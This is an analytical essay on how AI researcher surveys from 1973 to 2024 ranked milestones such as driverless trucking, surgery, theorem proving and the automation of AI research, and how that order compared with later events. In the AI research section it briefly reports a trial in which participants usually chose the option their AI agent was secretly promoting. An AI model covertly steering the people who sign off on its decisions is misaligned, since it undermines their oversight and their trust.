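Respondents seem to have found it unusually hard to predict when AI research would be automated. In 2023, the fixed-probabilities version of the question about it was the one they skipped most often. When asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). They had just answered a question about AI researchers, which may have brought such jobs to mind.

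The job forecasts also conflict with another part of the survey. In 2023, respondents saw a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, earlier than their dates for surgeons and AI researchers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether they really expected AI to do AI research better than people for two generations while life went on as normal. The conflict probably arises because people give much later dates when a question mentions jobs instead of tasks. The four jobs are therefore best compared with each other, not with the milestones.

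### Driverless trucks

Trucks now carry freight on some American highways with nobody behind the wheel. Aurora, one of the leading companies, said in October 2026 that its trucks had driven more than 500,000 miles without a driver since its commercial launch, according to Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?* The company had about 30 trucks at the time. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reports that Aurora expects to have 200 by the end of the year and tens of thousands by 2030.

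Half a million miles is about what five long-haul drivers cover in a year. That is far too little to show whether the trucks have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, because large trucks in the United States travel tens of millions of miles between fatal crashes.

Mileage also doesn't measure most of the variety in a truck driver's job. Aurora's trucks keep to set routes, such as Interstate 45 between Dallas and Houston. Its competitor Kodiak is prioritizing highways too, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026), and has so far carried IKEA's goods with a safety observer on board. Human drivers also have to handle city streets, snow, crowded loading yards and loads that come loose.

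Rule changes may remove some parts of a truck driver's job even if no machine can do them. US rules require the driver of a truck stopped on the shoulder to put out warning triangles, which a driverless truck can't do. In October 2026 the federal regulator let companies use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The exemption lasts until October 2031, according to Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027*. A drivers' association and safety groups had opposed it. The change made the job easier to automate, whether or not the beacons are as safe as the triangles.

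Companies expect driverless trucks to match the cost of ordinary ones by 2028. If they are right, highway haulage could meet the survey's standard close to the predicted date of 2027, though the full job of driving a truck will probably take longer.

### Shops and sales

Retail sales is harder to assess because it combines conversation with physical work. Machines have handled some sales conversations well for years. In a 2019 study, Xueming Luo and colleagues had either a chatbot or a person phone about 6,200 customers of a financial company to sell them loans. When customers didn't know they were talking to a machine, the chatbot sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers at the start of the call that they were talking to a chatbot cut its sales by about 80%.

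That drop arguably shouldn't count against the machine, since the survey excluded the intrinsic advantages of being human. But the calls were short and covered only one product, while a shop assistant has to handle whatever customers ask about.

Running a shop has proved harder. In 2025 Anthropic let its Claude model manage a small shop in its office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people filled the shelves. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave discounts to people who asked. A later version of the shop, run by newer models, did better.

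Amazon has automated a different part of retail, using cameras and sensors that let shoppers leave without checking out. In 2024 it began removing the system from its large American grocery shops. Even if the system worked perfectly, it would replace cashiers rather than salespeople, who find products, give advice and tidy the displays. In clothing shops they also fold clothes, and robots haven't yet reached the laundry milestone. Automating retail sales may therefore depend as much on robots as on sales agents, and 2031 looks early for the whole job.

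### Surgery

Surgeons already use robots in many operations, but they usually control every movement. Autonomous surgery is much rarer, and the best public demonstrations have used pigs or pig organs.

In 2022 Hamed Saeidi and colleagues reported that their robot had joined the cut ends of the intestine in four living pigs, with more even stitches than human surgeons made. People prepared the site and approved the robot's plan before it began. In 2025 Ji Woong Kim, Axel Krieger and colleagues, from the same laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, reported on a robot that had learned from videos of surgeons. It clipped and cut the duct and artery of all eight pig gallbladders in the test without help, a procedure of 17 steps. It was slower than a surgeon, and the organs were outside the body, so there was no breathing or bleeding.

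Machines perform some surgical steps by themselves. Lasers reshape the cornea, and some robots cut bone in knee replacements. In each case a surgeon plans the work in advance and can stop the machine.

These results measure how well a robot carries out a procedure under prepared conditions. They don't cover deciding whether to operate, recognising unusual anatomy or responding when something goes wrong, which are a large part of a surgeon's training. Respondents didn't expect a machine surgeon until 2053, so the slow progress is consistent with their forecast.

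### AI research

The most striking figures for any of the four jobs come from the companies that build AI. Anthropic grades its research and development work on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of this work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude now writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merges into its codebase. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour.

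In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

None of these figures measures the quality of the research. OpenAI's ratio measures effort, so an agent that spends a day on a useless experiment adds as much to it as one that spends a day making a discovery. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and both companies benefit from appearing to be far ahead.

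The amount of code is also a poor measure of the speed of research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the non-profit METR, gives his own opinion that other work can limit the benefit of faster coding. Suppose a researcher spends half of each week coding, and each project needs the same mix of coding and other work as before. Even if coding took no time, the researcher could finish at most twice as many projects.

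#### Evidence from outside the companies

Independent tests have had more mixed results. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with an OpenAI model on one of the papers had much the same outcome. Two papers are a small sample, researchers may judge rival answers to their own questions harshly, and both companies have since released stronger models. But unlike the companies' figures, the test measured whether experts would accept the finished research.

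METR tests AI models and reviews companies' claims about them. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

In November METR published its own assessment. As Pistillo and colleagues summarise it, AI is probably helping Anthropic improve its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This is probably the best outside evidence that AI is speeding up the work. But a company can double its speed while still relying on its researchers, and well-specified tasks require the least judgement from them.

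*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), whose authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a similar mixture. The best systems complete research tasks that take experts hours to days, up from tasks that take experts seconds in 2023. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve. Some tentative extrapolations in the paper suggest that AI will automate months-long projects in mid-2028.

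People still choose the overall direction of research and make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model, but their part is shrinking. Pistillo and colleagues describe an Anthropic project in which AI agents designed every experiment and people only set the direction. They also cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, participants chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. People who sign off on a decision may therefore have done less of the thinking behind it than it appears.

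### Is AI researcher still likely to come last?

There is a reasonable case that fully automating the researcher's job is still a long way off. The survey asked about the whole job, and the work left for people includes choosing a worthwhile question and telling whether a surprising result is real. The rejected papers suggest that agents can do the engineering long before they can make these judgments. Going from 26% to 100% could therefore take much longer than from 1% to 26%. Driverless vehicles, similarly, could handle ordinary roads many years before anyone trusted one without a driver.

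The case against the predicted order seems stronger, at least when comparing AI research with surgery. AI research takes place mostly on computers, so agents can attempt thousands of experiments at once, and a failed one usually wastes only computing time. A surgical robot has to learn from real or simulated tissue, and its mistakes can kill someone. The labs with the most resources are also trying to automate AI research. Pistillo and colleagues report that these labs expect that, in 2027 or 2028, AI will develop its successors without people.

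Those dates deserve some scepticism, given who is setting them, but other researchers no longer treat the idea as remote. Cybernews polled 103 of them in October 2026. About 26% thought AI capable of improving itself with little human help already existed, and another 21% expected it within two years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The sample is small and the question differs from the survey's, but those timelines are much shorter than the 80 to 124 years that the survey's respondents gave in 2016.

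Surgeon now looks more likely than AI researcher to be the last of the four occupations to become automatable. If so, respondents will have predicted the wrong order for two jobs that they placed far apart: 34 years among respondents in Europe, 78 in Asia and 83 in North America. The gaps for Asia and North America are about twice the largest predicted gap between two milestones that were reached in the reverse order.

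It is much less clear whether AI research will also become automatable before trucking and retail. Driverless trucks already carry freight for paying customers, but only on easy routes, and a shop assistant's job needs robots that don't exist yet. If AI companies' timetables are even roughly right, AI research could become automatable first, although respondents put it last.

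## Did later surveys correct the order?

Later surveys only partly corrected the order. AI Impacts asked new groups of researchers about the same 32 milestones in 2022 and 2023, and the 2022 respondents corrected some of the worst mistakes. They expected AI to match the best Putnam entrants in the same year it learned to fold laundry, while the 2016 respondents had put these about 30 years apart. But they still expected Angry Birds first and publishable theorems last, and they gave future dates to tasks that machines had already done. Overall, their order fits the record only slightly better than the 2016 order.

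### The later rounds

Zhang and colleagues ran the first follow-up in late 2019 and used forecasts from 296 researchers. Respondents gave AI an even chance of writing a *New York Times* best-seller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 answers when analysed in the same way. The team suggested recent advances in language models might explain the change. Respondents also gave earlier dates for assembling any LEGO set and for composing a Top 40 song. The LEGO forecast moved in the wrong direction, since no robot has yet met even the lenient standard for that task.

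Zhang's team reworded many of the 2016 questions, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) points out, so a new date could reflect either a new opinion or the new wording. The 2022 survey, run between June and August, is easier to compare with the 2016 one because AI Impacts reused almost all of the questions. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Alexander reports that only about 6% of them had also taken part in 2016, so the changes between the two surveys mostly reflect different respondents rather than people changing their minds.

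The questions in the October 2023 survey were nearly identical to the earlier ones, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The survey had 2,778 respondents, and each milestone received around 250 forecasts instead of a few dozen. Grace and colleagues widened the sample from two conferences to six publication venues and found that this had no notable effect on opinion. In the journal version of the study, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. Differences in who answered are therefore unlikely to explain much of the change in the forecasts.

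### From 2016 to 2022

The table compares the 2016 medians from the fixed-probabilities framing with the 2022 medians that Alexander lists. The 2016 dates differ slightly from the predicted years in earlier sections because those years combine both framings. The last column repeats the lenient grades.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Reached (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Open |
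| StarCraft | 2021 | 2025 | Open |
| Group unfamiliar objects | 2020.5 | 2025 | 2020 |
| Simple Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| History essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2022 |
| Factoid questions | 2021 | 2026.5 | 2022 |
| Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Sort long lists | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 2021 | 2027 | 2021 |
| Laundry | 2021.5 | 2027 | Open |
| Telephone banking | 2022 | 2027 | Open |
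| Translate like a fluent amateur | 2023 | 2027 | 2023 |
| Recognise an object from one picture | 2024 | 2027 | 2023 |
| Transcribe speech | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| LEGO | 2026 | 2027 | Open |
| All Atari games | 2026 | 2027 | 2020 |
| Read aloud like an actor | 2026 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Song in an artist's style | 2026 | 2027 | 2024 |
| Filmed scene from a new angle | 2026 | 2027 | 2021 |
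| Laws of a virtual world | 2026 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Translate speech after subtitled films | 2026 | 2028 | Open |
| Top 40 song | 2026 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Explain game moves | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Go with human-sized training | 2024.5 | 2032 | Open |
| Questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Five-kilometre race | 2026 | 2032 | 2026 |
| Random game within ten minutes | 2026 | 2032 | 2026 |
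| Newly discovered language | 2036 | 2032 | Open |
| Best-seller | 2046 | 2032 | Open |
| Publishable theorems | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the predicted dates moved later for 27 of the 32 milestones. They moved earlier for theorems (by 29 years), the Putnam (24), the best-seller (14), the newly discovered language (4) and simple Python (1). The median predictions ranged from 3 to 50 years away in 2016 but only from 2 to 15 in 2022.

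Some of these changes clearly improved the order. The history essay moved ahead of laundry, and the Putnam moved ahead of the foot race. Playing Go with only as much training as a human gets, which AI has not yet achieved, moved from the first half of the list to near the end. Other changes made the order worse. Respondents in 2022 expected AI to reach 25 other milestones before it could give good answers to questions that have no definite answer, but ChatGPT did this a few months later.

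Many of the predicted dates are tied, so they don't put the milestones in order. Half of the 2022 medians are exactly 2027, five years after the survey, and another six are exactly ten years after it. In 2016 the most common answer was ten years. The Putnam had been predicted to come later than laundry, but in 2022 the two were tied, along with poker, LEGO and a dozen others.

### Future dates for things machines had already done

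Pluribus beat professional poker players in 2019, but AI Impacts kept the poker question in its 2022 survey to match the 2016 one. The median respondent in 2016 had expected a machine to play that well by 2019, while the median respondent in 2022 expected it by 2027. Alexander dates two other milestones, grouping unfamiliar images and writing simple Python, to 2021, but respondents in 2022 expected both in 2025.

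On the lenient grades, AI had reached three more milestones before the survey (the two Atari tasks and re-creating a filmed scene), but respondents put all three in 2027. Anyone who knew what AI could already do would have placed all six finished tasks ahead of the other 26, for a concordance (the share of pairs in the right order) of 1. The 2022 medians score 0.72, so part of the error in their order came from misjudging what AI could already do.

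Alexander considers whether these were unfair trick questions. Respondents could have answered zero, and a few did, but others may have assumed that nobody would ask about a finished task and that they had misunderstood. To check, he looks at five milestones that his judges credited to ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey closed. Nobody had publicly reached those by then, so respondents had no reason to suspect a trick. They still predicted waits of four to ten years, much as they did for other hard problems.

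This is good evidence against the trick-question explanation, but the five tasks were harder to judge than poker. The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year. If ChatGPT did all five in November, they were already feasible in the summer, and the right answer was zero, not three months. People outside OpenAI could hardly have known that, whereas the poker program Pluribus had been public for three years.

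Some respondents may still have answered as they did because they doubted that the systems met the exact wording of the milestones. A strict reader could object that Pluribus never entered a tournament or that Codex had trained on human-written code.

Ignorance probably matters too. Respondents got random tasks, so a speech recognition researcher might have had to predict the date of the poker milestone without having heard of Pluribus.

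### Do people give whatever wait sounds reasonable?

Alexander's explanation starts from Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts tend to put transformative AI about 30 years away, no matter when people make them. He suspects that researchers often choose a number for what it conveys. They might say "six years", in 2016 or in 2022, to convey that a problem is hard but not impossible and that they support the people working on it. If AI first managed the task in 2023, the 2016 respondents would look prescient and the 2022 respondents foolish, although both had meant the same thing.

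Between the two surveys, which were six years apart, the forecast dates moved later by a median of three years. They would not have moved if people had kept to the same dates, and would all have moved by six years if people had kept predicting the same wait. Alexander concludes that the truth is about halfway between the two.

That figure probably overstates the case for fixed waits. Nine of the 2016 medians fell in 2022 or earlier, including those for laundry, StarCraft and Angry Birds. By the summer of 2022, anyone who didn't believe machines had done these tasks had to give a later date, whether or not they thought in fixed waits. Among the other 23 milestones, the median shift was only one year. Respondents in 2022 expected most of the tasks that had been forecast as ten years away in 2016 to take five more years, so the predicted dates had hardly changed.

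Fixed waits also can't explain a wrong order. If respondents in 2022 had given the same number of years until each milestone as in 2016, every predicted date would have moved six years later and the order would have stayed the same.

A weaker version of Alexander's idea fits the order better: people may sort tasks into a few rough groups, such as "five years" for hard ones and "ten years" for very hard ones. This would leave little order within each group. In 2022, 22 of the 32 medians were exactly five or ten years away, but the survey had no question about how respondents chose their numbers, and careful forecasters also round.

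### How well did the 2022 order fit events?

Alexander calls the correlation between the 2022 survey's order and what happened "truly abysmal", at around 0.1 to 0.2 depending on the method. He doesn't explain his methods, but two natural ones give results in that range. If the nine milestones he counts as reached are scored 1 and the other 23 are scored 0, the correlation with how soon respondents expected each task is 0.18. Among the nine alone, the predicted and actual years correlate at 0.13.

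The concordance, which is this report's calculation from his table, looks better. Comparing the nine reached milestones with the 23 unreached ones gives 207 pairs. Respondents put 115 in the right order and 45 in the wrong order, and tied 47, for a concordance of 0.67. (His first table counts two more milestones as reached, and including them makes no difference to the result.)

These figures describe much the same performance on different scales. Guessing gives a correlation of 0 but a concordance of 0.5. Rescaling concordance so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect order scores 1 turns 0.67 into 0.34.

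Because the outcome is yes-or-no, the correlation would have been only 0.53 even if AI had reached exactly the nine milestones that respondents expected first. The actual 0.18 is about a third of that, which agrees well with 0.34. By either measure, the predicted order was poor but better than guessing. Two tasks, explaining game moves and answering questions with no definite answer, account for 34 of the 45 wrong pairs.

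Even 0.67 overstates how well respondents predicted the order, because it includes poker, Python and grouping images, which were not predictions about the future. For the six milestones that Alexander dates to after the survey, respondents put 65 pairs in the right order and 41 in the wrong order, with 32 tied. That is a concordance of 0.59, and about a quarter of random orders would do as well.

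The next table applies the same tests to the 2016 medians.

| Test | 2016 medians | 2022 medians |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's grades: nine reached against 23 unreached | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Alexander's grades: six reached after the 2022 survey against 23 unreached | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Lenient grades, late 2026: all 32 milestones | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Lenient grades, late 2026: 26 milestones still open in mid-2022 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

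By Alexander's grades, people forecasting in 2016 predicted which tasks AI would achieve in late 2022 and early 2023 slightly better than people forecasting a few months beforehand. Over the longer period, the 2022 order is slightly more accurate. About three-quarters of its advantage in the last row comes from the later date for Go. None of these gaps is large enough to show that either group understood the order better.

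### The 2023 survey

In 2023, by contrast, Grace and colleagues found that the combined estimates had moved earlier since 2022 for 21 of the 32 milestones and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. If the expected waits had stayed the same, the dates would have moved a year later, so the average wait had shrunk by about two years. A likely reason is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys.

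In 2016, the combined estimates put 12 of the 32 milestones more than ten years away. By 2023, they put only two that far away: working out the laws of a virtual world, at 12 years, and proving publishable theorems, at 22. The virtual world estimate looks like a new mistake. Under the lenient grading, AI reached that milestone in 2025 but has not yet reached the laundry and LEGO milestones, which respondents expected sooner.

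The theorem forecast of 22 years implies 2045. The comparable 2016 forecast was 43 years, or 2059, so the expected date moved 14 years earlier. The 2037 in the 2022 table is not directly comparable because it is the median from one group of respondents, while the 22 years is a combined estimate.

#### Novels before theorems

Respondents in 2023 expected AI to write a best-selling novel before 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. That was more than 15 years before they expected AI to prove publishable theorems. The combined estimates from 2016 gave the same order, with the novel ten years ahead.

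On the lenient grades, AI reached the theorem milestone in 2026, while no machine-written novel is yet known to have made the *New York Times* list. The predicted dates for the novel had moved closer, from the 2040s or 2050s in the 2016 answers to the 2030s in 2019 and 2022, and then to before 2030. Respondents seem to have taken progress in language models as a sign that novels were near, but not that mathematical proofs were.

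The reversal is not certain, because both tasks are still open under the strict rule and an author could put a largely machine-written book on the best-seller list without telling anyone. If a machine-written novel becomes a best-seller before 2030, the predicted date for the novel will have been right, and the error will be entirely in the date for theorems.

#### The new tasks

AI Impacts added seven tasks in 2023, and the forecasts for some of them repeat the pattern. (Grace and colleagues write that all but four of the 39 tasks fell within ten years, but they go on to list six that did not.) Four of the additions were more than ten years away:

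| Task added in 2023 | Expected wait (years) | Implied year |
|---|---|---|
| Replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper | 12 | 2035 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 | 2040 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 19 | 2042 |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 | 2050 |

Respondents expected a machine to wire a house ten years before one solved a famous mathematical problem. In 2026, AI companies claimed solutions to several such problems, including OpenAI's for Navier–Stokes and half of the Yang–Mills problem, but mathematicians have not finished checking them. No robot is known to have wired a new home. If even one of the solutions is correct, the task that respondents ranked last of all 39 will have been done before the wiring and about 24 years earlier than they expected.

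The two machine-learning tasks are harder to place in the order. The rejected results in Kirgis and colleagues' test fall some distance short of a high-quality paper, but they are much closer to one than a forecast of 2042 would suggest.

### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio reports that the predicted date for human-level AI moved from 2047 to 2042. Its account does not cover the individual milestones, and the change in the overall date does not show whether their predicted order changed, since the dates for every task could have moved by the same amount.

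The survey team thinks its sample probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the conferences and journals it draws names from. This could affect the predicted order of milestones more than the overall date. In the summer of 2022, the people building ChatGPT were best placed to know that AI would soon be able to answer questions, ahead of folding laundry.

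## Did earlier generations of AI researchers misjudge the order too?

Earlier AI researchers also made large mistakes about the order, but mostly different ones. Respondents in 2016 expected mathematics far too late, whereas the founders of the field had expected it almost immediately. In 1973, experts thought machines would learn to play any board game and teach children before they could take dictation, but dictation came at least 20 years before either.

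Few early predictions cover enough tasks to imply an order. The best evidence comes from two surveys, done in 1973 and 2009. A well-known list from 1957 and a sceptic's classification from 1965 are also worth checking, though each gives the view of only one or two people.

### Four predictions from 1957

In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, made four predictions for the next ten years. Simon had presented the predictions at a banquet for operations researchers in November 1957. Simon and Newell expected a computer to become world chess champion (unless the rules barred it), discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or statements about programs.

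All four predictions have the same deadline, so they don't put the tasks in order, but they imply that the tasks were about equally close.

Chess has the clearest date. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 30 years after the deadline. In 1968 the strongest chess programs were still well below master level, according to AGIRecord, an anonymous online catalogue of AI predictions.

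The date for the theorem depends on what counts as important. In 1996 a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, but the result mattered mainly to specialists. An OpenAI model's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture in May 2026 is a stronger candidate, although people had posed both problems.

The music milestone is harder to date. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's composing program for real Bach. Counting that as the milestone is lenient, because concert listeners are not critics and the program was imitating a composer people already admired.

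The psychology prediction has not come true, but it was more about psychologists than machines. In a book chapter on Simon, Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote him as saying that programs are theories in the same sense as the differential equations of physics. Most psychologists never adopted the practice of treating programs as theories.

On the most generous readings, machines therefore reached the theorem, music and chess milestones within about a year of each other. Simon and Newell would then have been roughly right to expect all three at the same time, but they expected them three decades too early. If the 2026 result is the only one important enough to count, the theorem came 29 years after the chess.

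Either way, their mistake about mathematics was the opposite of the one respondents made in 2016. Others made the same mistake. According to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Herbert Gelernter, whose own program proved theorems from school geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years.

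The early optimism had some basis. Newell, Simon and a colleague wrote a program that proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous logic textbook, and Hao Wang later wrote one that proved all 52 in under five minutes. But people had already proved those theorems, and simple mechanical rules were enough to find the proofs.

### Why famous predictions are weak evidence

People remember Simon and Newell's list largely because it failed. Hardly anyone repeats a cautious prediction that came true, so a collection of famous quotations will make early researchers look like worse forecasters than they were.

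The quotations themselves can also be misleading. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of them to their original sources and found that people often exaggerate the hype. The best-known is Simon's 1960 claim that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same passage, Simon wrote that people would keep their greatest advantage in areas including work in rough, irregular surroundings (such as operating earth-moving equipment), some kinds of open-ended problem solving, and face-to-face service.

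That passage does imply an order, and the part about rough surroundings has held up well. A heap of crumpled clothes is irregular in much the way Simon meant, and robots still can't fold clothes as well as a shop employee, even though AI has matched the best Putnam entrants. On this comparison, Simon did better in 1960 than the survey's respondents did in 2016. The part about problem solving seems to have held up less well, at least if it includes mathematical research.

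Another famous prediction, credited to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, may not be his. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, but he denied saying it. The article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald", and Muehlhauser thinks there are many reasons to doubt it.

Surveys from the period are much less optimistic than the quotations. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose 20 to 50 years, and 42% chose more than 50. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that public statements tend to be more optimistic than surveys. The 1972 poll covered only one milestone, so it doesn't imply an order, but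 it is a good reason to give surveys more weight than quotations.

### The 1973 survey

Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, asked experts about 21 product ideas from which an imaginary company, Artificial Intelligence Products, Inc., had to choose what to build. Workshop members thought many of these, including the eight in the table below, were feasible and would probably be available within 15 years.

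In a separate study using the Delphi method, 41 AI experts answered anonymously, saw the group's answers and could then revise their own. Answering all three rounds took about five hours. Respondents in the 2016 survey had a 12-minute questionnaire and never saw each other's answers.

The survey team wrote in IEEE Spectrum (1974) that some experts considered the revisions a waste of effort and answered half-heartedly. The team had also asked people to rate their own expertise, but real experts tended to rate themselves too low and novices too high. Most ratings ended up in the middle, so the team could not give much extra weight to those who knew most.

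The table shows eight of the products. The last column gives rough dates on a lenient reading.

| Product | Prototype expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Identify people by voice, fingerprint or face | Late 1970s | About 1980, for fingerprints |
| Factory robot that can see and handle parts | About 1980 | About 1980, for simple jobs |
| Take spoken orders from a large catalogue | About 1980 | Mid-1990s |
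| Play many games well and learn new ones | By 1980 | 2017 |
| Diagnose illness using data directly from patients | About 1980 | 2024 |
| Tutor students nearly as well as a teacher | Early 1980s | 2023 |
| Type out normal speech accurately | Mid-1980s | 1997 |
| Replace hearts, livers, lungs and other organs | Mid-1980s | 1982, for hearts only |

Some of these dates are for systems that only partly met the milestones. The 2017 date is for DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, but not bridge or Monopoly. The 2024 date is for a Google chatbot that diagnosed actors posing as patients more accurately than family doctors did, but it worked only by text and had no laboratory tests. Tutors based on GPT-4 appeared in 2023, and the first widely sold program for dictating at normal speed came out in 1997.

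Artificial organs depend more on medicine than on AI, so it makes sense to leave them out. The other seven products form 21 pairs, but in three of them the actual dates are too close to call. Of the remaining 18 pairs, the experts ordered nine correctly and three incorrectly, and gave six the same date. Counting each tie as half, their concordance is 12/18, or 0.67, close to the 0.63 for the 2016 survey on the lenient grades. With only seven products and such rough dates, the similarity doesn't mean much.

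All three wrong pairs involve dictation. The experts expected it last of the seven, but it came 20 years before the game player and more than 25 before the tutor and the diagnostician. According to IEEE Spectrum, part of their pessimism came from the team's belief that a computer could not even divide speech into words without knowing the structure of the language, and often the meaning. Later programs learned dictation from statistical patterns in recorded speech and text, with little understanding of what was said.

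Whether the experts were right about the factory robot depends on how much of the survey's description it has to meet. Around 1980, General Motors was using a camera to guide a robot arm that picked castings off a conveyor belt. If that is enough, the forecast seems to have been a success, unlike the 2016 forecast about laundry. But a factory can control the lighting and the shape of the parts, and the survey described a robot that could do inspection and assembly in a wide variety of factories. If the full description counts, the robot is arguably still unfinished, the concordance falls to 0.58, and the experts made an error much like the one about laundry by placing a physical task among the first.

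These predictions most clearly resemble those in the later surveys in how closely they were spaced. The experts expected all eight prototypes within about a decade, from the late 1970s to the mid-1980s, but the tasks in the table were achieved over more than 40 years. Respondents in 2022 similarly put most of the 32 milestones either five or ten years away. Both groups seem to have had little idea how much harder some tasks were than others, even when they ranked them correctly.

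### A sceptic's order

Dreyfus sorted tasks into four groups by how far he thought digital computers could go with them, which amounts to a predicted order without dates. The table lists the groups from easiest to hardest.

| Kind of task | Examples | How far programs could go |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation, solving mazes by trial and error | Programmable |
| Simple formal problems | Checkers, reading a typed page | Programmable |
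| Complex formal problems | Chess, Go, proving harder theorems | Only a small way |
| Non-formal problems | Translating ordinary language, riddles, recognising distorted patterns | Out of reach |

For the last group, Dreyfus argued that people can use facts they haven't explicitly considered. Someone betting on a horse usually looks at its age, jockey and past results, but a quarrel between the jockey and the owner, or countless other things, could also decide the race. A program would never finish checking every such fact, but if it ignored them, it would sometimes miss one that mattered. He thought people avoid this problem by keeping facts that might matter at the edge of their attention.

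The first two groups mostly describe what programs could already do in 1965, so the real prediction is that complex formal problems would be solved before non-formal ones. The prediction was right for chess. Deep Blue won in 1997, well before programs matched people at sorting varied photographs in about 2015, and before GPT-4's translations in 2023. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, at about the same time as programs matched people at sorting photographs and before GPT-4's translations.

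Dreyfus wrongly placed advanced mathematics before the translation of ordinary language. AI translated ordinary language about two years before it matched the best Putnam entrants and three years before it proved publishable theorems. Respondents in 2016 correctly put translation first, but expected the Putnam milestone to come 26 years later.

A more recent look at Dreyfus's paper supports this. In *Alchemy and AI*, lecture notes from May 2024, Wollowski (2024) wrote that neural networks now outperformed people in three of the four fields Dreyfus had found stagnating (games, translation and pattern recognition), but not in the fourth, problem solving. "Outperformed" is too strong for translation, and results in mathematics since then have weakened the exception for problem solving. Still, problem solving, which includes theorem proving, seems to have come last.

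Dreyfus was also wrong that digital computers could not do non-formal tasks at all, because neural networks can do them and run on digital computers. But he allowed that some other kind of machine might succeed, and quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who imagined a computer that works with patterns and vague similarities. Neural networks fit that description fairly well, though Shannon and Dreyfus expected such a computer to need different hardware.

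Dreyfus thought everyday abilities were harder to program than formal ones. This view resembles Moravec's paradox, the later claim that tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines, and vice versa. But Dreyfus's table contains no physical tasks, so it doesn't show whether he would have avoided the mistake about laundry.

### The 2009 survey

The last of the earlier predictions comes from people trying to build human-level AI. In March 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence in Washington. They asked when AI would pass a Turing test by seeming human in conversation, solve problems as well as a third-grader (aged eight or nine), do science worthy of a Nobel prize, and become superhuman.

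*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reported that respondents disagreed strongly about both the timing and the order of the milestones. They agreed only that superhuman AI would come last or at the same time as the others. That is close to true by definition, since a machine better than people at everything could also do third-grade schoolwork.

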